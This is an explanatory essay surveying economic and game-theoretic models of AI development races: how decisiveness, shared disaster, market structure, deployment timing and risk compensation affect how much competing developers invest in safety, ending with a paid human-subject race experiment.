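These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for AI developers and the report contains no data. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version, makes its practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". The results depend heavily on several of the assumptions.

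The model assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* says this creates a cliff in the payoff. If two teams are level, the tiniest cut in safety turns a certain loss into a certain win, so a tiny extra risk of disaster always seems worth it. A commenter on the essay used the cliff to explain the model's finding that information about rivals can increase the risk. A team that doesn't know where its rival stands can't tell what a small cut will achieve, which smooths the cliff. The commenter thought that such cliffs mostly don't exist in practice, since nobody knows who will win and a company can profit from coming second.

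In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. Its chance depends on the size of its lead and on the race's decisiveness, *m*. A lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time if m = 10 but only 52% if m = 1. The original model, in which the highest score always wins, is the limit as m grows without bound. They find that less decisive races are usually safer, and that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high.

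The original model may also understate the danger, because it assumes that the losers never build anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that real races proceed through a series of tests, any of which can go wrong, so they let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too. When two teams know nothing about their capabilities, e = µ = 1, and the winner's and loser's safety count equally, each team's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each team has less reason to be cautious because part of its caution now benefits a rival it would hate to see win.

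The teams also choose only once and compete for a single prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams compete over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety works faster, but customers may find out and refuse its products. If such a team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the market instead of 50%. A one-in-six chance of exposure in each round cancels that gain, if we ignore the cost of precautions. The risk of losing customers gives companies a reason to be safe that the one-shot model leaves out, but only for faults that customers can discover before a disaster.

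Models that include time also let a team wait, whereas teams in the original model can't stop and can respond to danger only by taking more precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a risky technology. In it, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. In another recent model, by Fudenberg and Koh, disaster can strike at any moment as two firms advance. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms in that model can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

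The score c − s always falls as safety rises. That is too pessimistic for methods that also improve the product, such as the training that made language models follow instructions. A team will take any precaution that raises its score, even if it ignores the risk of disaster. The model therefore applies only to precautions that do not raise the score, which may be the ones that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

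The model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that only the team that ignored safety suffers, although it reports that spreading the harm to others doesn't change its results. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the disaster global but let states differ in how much they care about it, assuming that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding casualties. In their model, risk rises when more of the competitors are autocracies. A democracy is also less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects an autocracy to neglect safety more.

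The assumption that all teams have equal enmity also matters. In the race with public capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the second team's enmity rather than the leader's own. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 can choose a safety of 0.5 if its rival's enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if its rival's enmity is 1. So a company that would happily see a competitor succeed may still have to cut corners if the competitor doesn't feel the same way. The model also caps enmity at 1, which leaves out rivals who would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

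A team can have reason to hurry even without enmity toward its rivals. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers a careful team behind a reckless rival. Suppose the careful team has a 10% chance of winning and would build a safe AI with probability 0.9, while the rival would do so with probability 0.3. The chance of a good outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36%. If the careful team goes halfway to copying its rival, its chance of winning rises to 30% and its safety falls to 0.6, but the chance of a good outcome rises to 39%. With the essay's algebra corrected by a commenter, some hurrying helps in this example whenever the careful team's chance of winning starts below 25%, however reckless the rival is. The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't respond by becoming more reckless. Any company that believes it is the careful one could also use this argument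 as an excuse to hurry.

Finally, each team in the model knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, whereas real developers don't. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that the physicist Edward Teller feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until the test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. This disagreement is dangerous in a race, because a team that underestimates the risk takes fewer precautions and is therefore more likely to win. Bostrom expected a large enough pool of competitors to contain at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If he is right, the winner's safety depends more on the beliefs of the most optimistic capable team than on those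 of a typical team.

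## When does competition push safety down, and when up?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the team with the highest score always wins a single prize, and safety always lowers a team's score. Later models by economists and political scientists change how much a small lead matters, who bears the losses from a disaster, and what a firm earns during the race. In most of these models competition still pushes safety down, but in some it makes firms wait for one another, or spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits.

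### How much a small lead counts

Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck decide part of the outcome, and their decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how large that part is. Take two states that know they have equal capability. If one cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about εm/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *e* is enmity. The cut also makes its technology more dangerous in the half of all races that it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so

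s = 2/(em),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. At e = 1, both states are fully safe when m is 2. When m is 4 they choose 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. When m is 10 they choose 0.2, and it is 80%.

If both states know that one leads by 0.5, then at m = 10 and e = 1 the leader chooses a safety of about 0.49 and the laggard about 0.13. The leader wins 80% of the time, and the probability of disaster is 58% instead of 80%. Making capabilities public can therefore raise or lower safety. Two states that discover they are level cut their safety drastically, while a state that discovers it is far ahead can be careful and still be likely to win.

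When capabilities are secret, strong states are careful and weak ones take risks, however close the race is. Lowering decisiveness (m), the degree to which a performance advantage determines who wins, improves safety faster when capabilities are public. In that case, the leader gives up most of its lead for safety, so the two states end up nearly level and small changes in performance greatly affect their chances of winning. A fall in m weakens that effect, and both states quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, the winner usually has a clearer margin, so a small fall in m hardly changes either state's chances and safety recovers slowly.

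Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, where µ is the highest possible capability. Public information was safer than private information when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6. At m = 6, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Even if luck plays no part, secrecy may help very little, since the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk at about 49% under both public and private information for these values of e and µ.

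The Cold War provides two examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if both sides had known the truth. They expect public information to intensify a close race, as the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, did. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but after Sputnik it sped up and launched its own satellite four months later.

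These cases fit the model loosely. The missile race was largely about numbers, not about cutting corners on a dangerous new technology. The United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965 after learning of its mistake, so a false belief can't explain most of the buildup. A wide gap can also raise the risk, as it does in a model by Stafford and colleagues (2021) when enmity is high.

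Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Secrecy and spending increased, and concern for safety declined. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an improved version of an existing one. If so, AI competitors have more reason to cut corners on safety once they agree on how to build the next system.

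### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, dividing the pool among more firms speeds up the industry and makes the resulting AGI more dangerous.

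A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. The industry has 2 units of resources and divides them equally among its firms. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. A firm that spends 1 unit on safety builds a perfectly safe AI, and one that spends 0.5 units leaves a 50% chance of disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 1. The equilibria are:

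| Firms | Speed, per firm | Safety, per firm | Speed, whole industry | Chance of disaster | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 64% | −0.27 |

With more firms, each has less to spend and puts a larger share of it into speed (20% with two firms, 27% with four). In this example, the critical market size is three firms. Above that, reaching AGI first has a negative expected value, yet firms still race. With four firms, each has an expected payoff of −0.55 if all of them race. A firm that dropped out while the others raced would have an expected payoff of −0.64, because it would still suffer any disaster they caused.

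Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. She and her colleagues think it could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to when to deploy.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, and more dangerous if the market is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms, because they would have less to spend on safety. The simple race above leaves out timing and doesn't reproduce this reversal.

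This result depends heavily on whether the pool is fixed. If each of the four firms in the example had a full unit of its own, the chance of disaster would be 27% instead of 64%. Most of the added risk therefore comes from dividing the pool, and only a little from the stronger temptation to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each new team brings its own capability, which is partly why adding teams sometimes lowered the risk in their model. A fixed pool describes advanced chips reasonably well, since factories can produce only so many in a year. It describes money less well, because a new company may attract investors who would not have backed the others.

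Competitive pressure can also push safety up. In the model, if one firm convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors respond by slowing down too, and all of them may be better off.

### When careless teams succeed and others copy them

Firms don't always calculate an equilibrium and may instead copy competitors that do well. In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues study 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy more successful teams. Some teams always work safely, some never do, and others work safely in the first round and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

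An unsafe team works *v* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*. Suppose *v* is 1.5, *p* is 0.6 and AGI is a few steps away, so that the prize for reaching it is much larger than anything a team earns from products on the way. Let the prize be worth 100 per round of work to a safe team that wins alone. Two safe teams get 50 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one finishes sooner and would earn 150 per round, but it keeps this only 40% of the time. It therefore expects 60, and its rival gets nothing. Two unsafe teams racing each other expect 30 each.

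This is another prisoner's dilemma. Safe work is better for the teams as a whole if the chance of disaster, p, is above 1 − 1/v. Unsafe work spreads if it does better on average against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, which happens when p is below 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, unsafe work spreads and leaves the teams worse off when p is between 33% and 78%.

When p is between 67% and 78%, a team facing a safe rival does better by working safely too. The game is then a stag hunt, but teams still end up working unsafely. At p = 0.75, for example, an unsafe team expects 37.5 against a safe rival and about 19 against an unsafe one, while a safe team expects 50 and 0. Averaged over the two cases, the unsafe team does slightly better because it loses less if it misjudges its rival.

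When the chance of disaster is above 78%, safe work spreads without any rules. Below 33%, unsafe work spreads and makes the teams better off, so Han and colleagues warn that strict safety rules would do harm in that range. But they measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which counts the benefit of finishing early and leaves out people outside the race. Few of those people would accept a 30% chance of a disaster that could kill them just because the developers gain on average.

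When more teams compete, unsafe work spreads even at higher levels of risk, and the range of risk in which safety wins without rules can disappear. This happens because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

If AGI is far away, income from products matters more than the final prize. An unsafe team may also be found out and lose that round's customers to a safe rival. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1 per round, v is still 1.5, the chance of being found out is 50% and the chance of disaster is only 10%. On average, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 1.35 each. But when a safe team faces an unsafe one, the safe team earns 1.8 and the unsafe team earns 1.08. Competition for customers therefore makes safety spread, even though the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe.

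The AI industry resembles both kinds of race, because companies earn a great deal from current products while hoping for a much larger prize. It also has far fewer than 100 leading competitors, so a model of gradual imitation is only a rough guide.

### Deploying too early or waiting for a rival

Testing before release takes time, and this delay is one form of the alignment tax. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first and deploy it later.

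Suppose two firms each have a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods if it is alone in the market. An unsafe one causes an accident that costs its owner 5, and the owner then withdraws it. When both firms are in the market, they split profits and costs equally. Testing takes the first period and reveals any fault. A firm that deploys alone without testing has an expected first-period payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

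But a firm that arrives first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Suppose it keeps 80%, and the two firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival tests first | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests first** | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.44 |
| **Firm deploys now** | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.30 |

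A firm that deploys while its rival tests loses 0.2 in the first period, then has an 80% chance of holding 80% of the market, for a total of 0.44. That is more than the 0.40 each firm would get if both tested first, so both deploy immediately and each gets 0.30.

If the first firm to deploy gets only a 65% share, deploying alone is worth 0.32, less than the 0.40 each firm gets if both test. But if one firm deploys, the other gets 0.30 by deploying too and 0.28 by testing, so both may still deploy if each expects the other to. With these numbers, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does if the first firm's share is below 62.5%. Both firms are certain to deploy only if that share is above 75%.

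Similarity between the systems makes rushing more attractive. If the faults were independent, the chance that both systems are safe would fall from 80% to 64%. A firm with a safe system would then be less likely to face a rival later, so getting in first would be worth less. Both firms could then test without either being tempted to rush, even if the first firm to deploy got an 80% share. Choi and colleagues worry about similarity because so many AI products are built on the same few models. A single alignment method used by every company could have the same effect if its failures were shared.

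Competition can also delay deployment. Suppose the first firm's share is only 55% and testing catches 87% of faults. If both firms deploy now, they get 0.30 each, and if both test first, they get about 0.28. But if only one deploys now, it gets 0.24, while the firm that waits gets 0.36 because it learns from its rival's experience whether its own system is safe. Each firm therefore waits, although both would earn more if both deployed.

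Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profits. If an accident would do society much more harm than it does the firms, the public may be better off when both wait. In their full model, as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing to waiting too long. At still higher risk, neither firm would deploy early even if they cooperated.

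The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but a firm might be unable to withdraw a system that escapes its control. A rival that waited to see what the system did could then suffer the disaster along with everyone else.

### Competition among firms that buy AI

Businesses that build products on someone else's model have their own reasons to want that model to be safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data.

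An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Taking customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so competition makes each agency invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. In Tsoy's model, lowering an agency's costs is worth (2 + γ(n − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to that agency as to the industry, where *n* is the number of agencies and γ is the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. If doubling the safety data halves the accidents, two agencies aim for 15% more data than would be best for the industry, and five aim for 53% more.

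Those figures compare investment with a benchmark that also changes as agencies are added. With five agencies, each sells less than it would with two, so a safer model saves each one less, and each aims for about 17% less safety data. More competition can therefore widen the gap between what firms invest and what the industry would prefer while making every product less safe.

The provider doesn't pay for the accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model, and how much more depends on its bargaining power. Suppose it captures half the benefit, its general safety data is only partly useful for the agencies' tasks, and the agencies still do some safety training of their own. Under one plausible assumption about how useful that data is, the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

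Adding agencies never reduces the provider's investment, because the same training benefits all of its customers. At first, though, the agencies cut their own training by more than the provider adds, so the total falls. Once the provider invests so much that the agencies have no reason to train at all, adding more agencies raises the total. Making the products more similar can also lower the total.

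Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data doesn't make the model less useful. The main version has only one provider, so it doesn't model a race between AI developers. It gives a reason to expect businesses to pay for a chatbot that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes, but it doesn't establish whether they would pay a developer to prevent a disaster when most of the victims have no contract with that developer.

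### Who pays, what buyers see and how much winning is worth

The simple race between firms with a fixed pool of resources becomes safer if a disaster hurts only the firm that causes it. With three firms, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%. Four firms would have no reason to race, since even a winner that spent everything on safety would have a 50% chance of gaining 1 and a 50% chance of losing 1. When a disaster hurts everyone, staying out doesn't protect a firm, so all four race.

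The deployment model shows the same thing. If the owner's loss from an unsafe system were 1 instead of 5, deploying now would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first period alone, so each firm would deploy immediately even without a rival. A race can make a company less careful, but a company that bears little of the harm may be careless even without one.

Market demand for safety depends on what buyers can see. Anthropic has promoted a "race to the top", in which a company makes safety a selling point and its competitors have to match it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* agrees that competition can bring some improvements, because customers complain about unreliable models. It quotes a chief executive who promised on a Sunday to deliver some fixes that same day.

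In the long race of Han and colleagues, with the earlier numbers but a 40% chance of disaster, unsafe work stops spreading once the chance of being found out reaches about 25% per round. In the short race, the chance of being found out makes almost no difference, because an exposed team loses a round's income from a market worth only 4 and can still win a prize worth 100 per round. Customers can therefore discipline a company that depends on their money, but they have much less influence on one that expects to win something far larger.

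The size of that prize, and how much of it the first company keeps, are in dispute. Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect a lasting advantage. More users provide more data for improving the model, customers find it costly to switch, and a company with better AI can use it to build the next version faster. They also cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), who argue that the data advantage may be weaker if competitors can get the same data or if extra data soon stops helping.

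Competitors act on their beliefs about these advantages, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk. In the race between two equal states at e = 1, if m is really 2 but both believe it is 10, each chooses a safety of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. Neither would have cut its safety at all if it had known how little a small lead was worth.

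## Does cheaper safety make AI safer?

Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align most AI systems, and every company and government learns about it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy might still be as dangerous as before. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), opens with this puzzle. The app lets users explore a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. They explore risk compensation as an explanation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a driver who trusts his seat belt may drive faster. A company in a race has a further reason to take more risk, because doing so can give it an advantage over a rival.

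### How competitors spend a breakthrough

In the model, the highest level of safety a company can reach falls as its system's performance rises. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built the app with Trager, compares this tradeoff to investing in shares, where higher returns come with higher risk. A breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also makes a more powerful system that used to be too dangerous look acceptable. If companies move up to that system, they lose some or all of the added safety.

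A simple contest with invented numbers shows how companies could lose all the safety gained from better methods. Two companies each choose a level of performance, *p*, and a company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability exp(−p/S), where exp is the exponential function and *S* measures how good the available safety methods are. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster and 0 otherwise. The loser always gets 0.

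Suppose both companies have chosen the same performance, p. If one raises its performance by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%, from 50% to 50.25%. Its chance of avoiding disaster falls by about p/S percent. The company stops raising performance when the two effects are equal, which happens at p = S/2. The chance of disaster is then 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, whatever the value of S. If a breakthrough doubles S, both companies double their performance, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster stays the same.

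### The performance boundary

Companies eventually reach a point where raising performance further is too expensive or nobody knows how to do it. Modeling Cooperation calls this the performance boundary. A company at the boundary can't trade extra safety for more performance, so a better safety method makes its system safer.

In the next table, the boundary is 2. Careful companies weigh the risk as above, while careless ones ignore it and always choose a performance of 2.

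| Quality of safety methods, S | Performance of careful companies | Risk with careful companies | Risk with careless companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 8 | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 16 | 2 | 12% | 12% |

Doubling S from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from the careless companies by 23 percentage points but doesn't change the risk from the careful ones. The careful companies become safer only after S has more than quadrupled, when they too are at the boundary. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the full model that small safety improvements help most when companies don't care much about safety, and that only the largest improvements are sure to help when companies are already cautious. The careful companies are still at least as safe as the careless ones in every row, so these results don't favor carelessness.

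The model treats the boundary as fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety breakthrough might also move the boundary outwards by helping researchers build more capable systems. Training on human feedback may be an example. If the boundary moved, even companies at the boundary would offset some of the safety gain, though probably less than cautious companies do.

### When the risk rises

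A safety improvement can even raise total risk. In the model by Trager and colleagues, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule determines how performance decides the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. The result arises more easily in two related models.

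The Effective Altruism Forum essay *notes on risk compensation* models a developer with no rivals. The developer chooses a capability *C* and survives with probability exp(−C/S), where *S* measures how good its safety methods are. It values survival at C + k, where *k* is how much better it considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is less than k. If k is 1, the developer builds nothing when S is 1, so the risk is zero. When S is 2, it chooses C = 1 and the risk is 39%. When S is 4, it chooses C = 3 and the risk is 53%. Better safety methods raise the risk in this model because they make a more capable AI worth building.

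The essay explains this with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If carrots become cheaper, she buys more of them but may buy fewer potatoes. Capability is like the carrots and survival like the potatoes. A method that lets a developer double capability at the same risk is like a discount on capability, so the developer may choose more capability and a lower chance of survival. A method that mainly protects a moderately capable system the developer was going to deploy anyway is more like a discount on survival.

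*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, shows how competition can produce the same reversal. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker, safer version once it knows enough, or wait until it understands the technology better. In one example, one state starts ahead, enmity is 0.3 and a weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it.

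If the most powerful version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, both states can do best by waiting, then deploying the weaker version if the laggard catches up. In this equilibrium, the model's formulas give about a 4% chance of a disaster during the race. If safety research then cuts the most powerful version's risk to 15%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the chance of a disaster during the race rises to about 16%.

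States that are more hostile to each other will accept more risk to deploy the powerful version, so they are more likely to be deploying it already. In that case, safety research reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers on weapons technology might sometimes wait to share a safety method until it would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer.

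### A price of safety in the 2013 model

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a more hopeful answer once the amount of performance lost to safety can vary. In their version, a team gives up one unit of its score for each unit of safety. In the following extension, which is not in their paper, a team gives up *c* units for each unit of safety, so a team with safety *s* gives up *cs*. As before, there are *n* teams, *e* is enmity, µ is the highest possible capability, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

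Cutting safety by a small amount now raises a team's chance of winning by *c* times as much as in the original model, while the added danger is the same. Equilibrium safety is therefore the original µ/(en) divided by *c*:

s = µ/(cen),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Each team gives up cs = µ/(en) of its score until it reaches full safety at s = 1. This amount doesn't depend on *c*, the score lost per unit of safety, so lowering *c* raises safety without making the teams faster. With four teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each gives up 0.25. At *c* = 1, safety is 0.25 and the probability of disaster is 75%. At *c* = 0.5, safety is 0.5 and the probability falls to 50%. At *c* = 0.25, every team is completely safe, and further reductions in *c* make the teams faster.

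Halving the performance penalty for safety lowers the risk in all three of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues study, whatever the teams know about capabilities. Dividing every score by the penalty *c* leaves the order of the teams unchanged, so a penalty of *c* has the same effect as changing µ to µ/c, and halving it has the same effect as doubling µ. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, halving the penalty lowers the risk from 67% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 67% to 42% if all capabilities are public.

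Sacrificing a constant amount of performance for safety works like a company's fixed limit on lost performance, which Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls a safety budget. Risk compensation amounts to a developer cutting that budget when safety requires giving up less performance.

### Why the models disagree

The models disagree about whether a safety breakthrough makes taking risks more or less rewarding. In the 2013 model, a team that wants an extra 0.1 of score must give up 0.1 of safety when each unit of safety lowers its score by 1, and 0.2 when each unit lowers it by 0.5. A breakthrough therefore makes cutting corners less worthwhile. In the model of two competing companies, better safety methods raise S. Raising performance by 0.1 lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by about 10% when S is 1 but by only 5% when S is 2, so a breakthrough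 makes extra performance more worthwhile.

This happens because a team in the 2013 model has a fixed capability. It can raise its score only by removing precautions, and its score without any precautions is the same no matter how much precautions would lower it. In the contest, by contrast, companies can build something more powerful.

The same kind of safeguard can fit either model. Anthropic's newer classifiers use so little extra computing that a company would gain almost no speed by leaving them out, as in the 2013 model. But the checks on Fable 5 accompanied the public release of a more powerful system, which looks more like the trade-off model. The release doesn't show that total risk rose.

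Real competitors may cancel out some, but not all, of the safety gained from a better method. Jensen and colleagues built a model to study computing prices and subsidies. In it, competitors divide their computing power between safety and performance, and safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. For two equal competitors, for whom a disaster is as bad as winning is good, one set of illustrative values gives a 17% chance of disaster. A breakthrough that doubles the return on safety spending lowers that chance to 12%. It would have fallen to 9% if neither competitor had changed its spending, but each spends 40% more on performance and a quarter less on safety.

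The result also depends on how complete the breakthrough is. In the original puzzle, the method aligns "many (but not all)" AI systems, so competitors can use their new freedom to build systems that it doesn't cover. If a method worked perfectly on every system with little loss of performance, companies could pursue more performance without bringing back the danger of misalignment. The models in which risk persists therefore describe a partial solution, and developers may not know that theirs is partial.

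### Misjudged safety and uneven adoption

A company responds to how safe it thinks a system is. In the contest between careful companies, suppose S doubles from 1 to 2 but both companies believe it has quadrupled. They raise performance from 0.5 to 2, and the risk rises from 39% to 63%. According to *notes on risk compensation*, people compensate less for a safety method when they underestimate how effective it is. One commenter suggested publicising how little a method has achieved whenever people overrate it.

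The puzzle also assumes that every competitor learns of the method, but those that do may not use it. Another essay, *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom*, argues that without regulation only cautious companies adopt new safeguards, which slows them down and lets reckless companies pull ahead. Investment and AI's help with AI research then widen the gap. The essay concedes that its weakest premise may be that cautious companies are slower. That premise is weaker still for a method that reduces performance only slightly, since a company that adopts it loses little time. The argument applies better to safeguards that continue to reduce performance substantially.

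Risk compensation also requires companies to be holding something back. A commenter on *notes on risk compensation* doubted that they were, and thought AI development might always proceed at nearly full speed. If so, companies already get as much performance as they can, and safety research simply makes AI safer. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected more once systems could bring enormous benefits at a large risk. Anthropic showed such restraint when it held back Mythos, although the danger there was mainly misuse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which lower risk can also change whether firms keep racing at all.

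The commenter also argued that safety research can help companies agree about how dangerous a system is. This matters most when companies are holding back, because the one that worries least might otherwise go ahead alone. A method for measuring danger could therefore reduce risk even if companies would cancel out all the benefit of a method for reducing danger by taking more risks.

### Cars, racing and aircraft

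Modeling Cooperation thinks risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of safety technology without eliminating them, and gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples. *notes on risk compensation* cites a more pessimistic study by Peltzman (1975), who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay still concludes that safety measures usually do some good where researchers have measured the effect.

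It reports especially strong evidence of compensation from NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Driving slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning, so drivers have reason to speed up when their cars become safer. Passenger aviation leaves much less room for compensation, because even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. Later safety improvements therefore greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. The earliest improvements, though, probably raised the total number of crashes, because nobody would fly in aircraft that crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes.

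AI companies resemble racing drivers more than airlines when a small lead in performance could win a large prize. Compensation could be stronger in AI than in racing or aviation, partly because an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the race, whereas a racing driver risks his own life. Modeling Cooperation lists such harm to outsiders, along with a lack of regulation, among the reasons to expect more compensation in new technologies. Both reasons applied less to the drivers Peltzman studied, who had to obey traffic laws and shared in the danger they caused.

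Compensation takes time, because a company must develop and deploy a more capable system before it can offset the added safety. Until then the risk is lower. *notes on risk compensation* warns that this delay makes the effect hard to measure, since a safety method may look successful for months or years before competitors finish responding to it. Researchers who compared accidents just before and just after a breakthrough would therefore tend to overestimate its lasting benefit.

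## What do people do when they are put in a race?

In the formal models, behaviour follows from assumptions about what competitors want and how well they calculate. Researchers have tested some of those assumptions by paying people to race each other. They have also run simulation games in which players can do almost anything.

### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant ran a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would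 be last.

Unsafe choices also earned more money immediately. If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to the player who had moved furthest or was split in a tie.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, for instance, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

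The next table gives the average earnings that Fernández Domingos and Han calculate for a player who always makes the same choice in a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, so Safe earns more only against a Safe rival.

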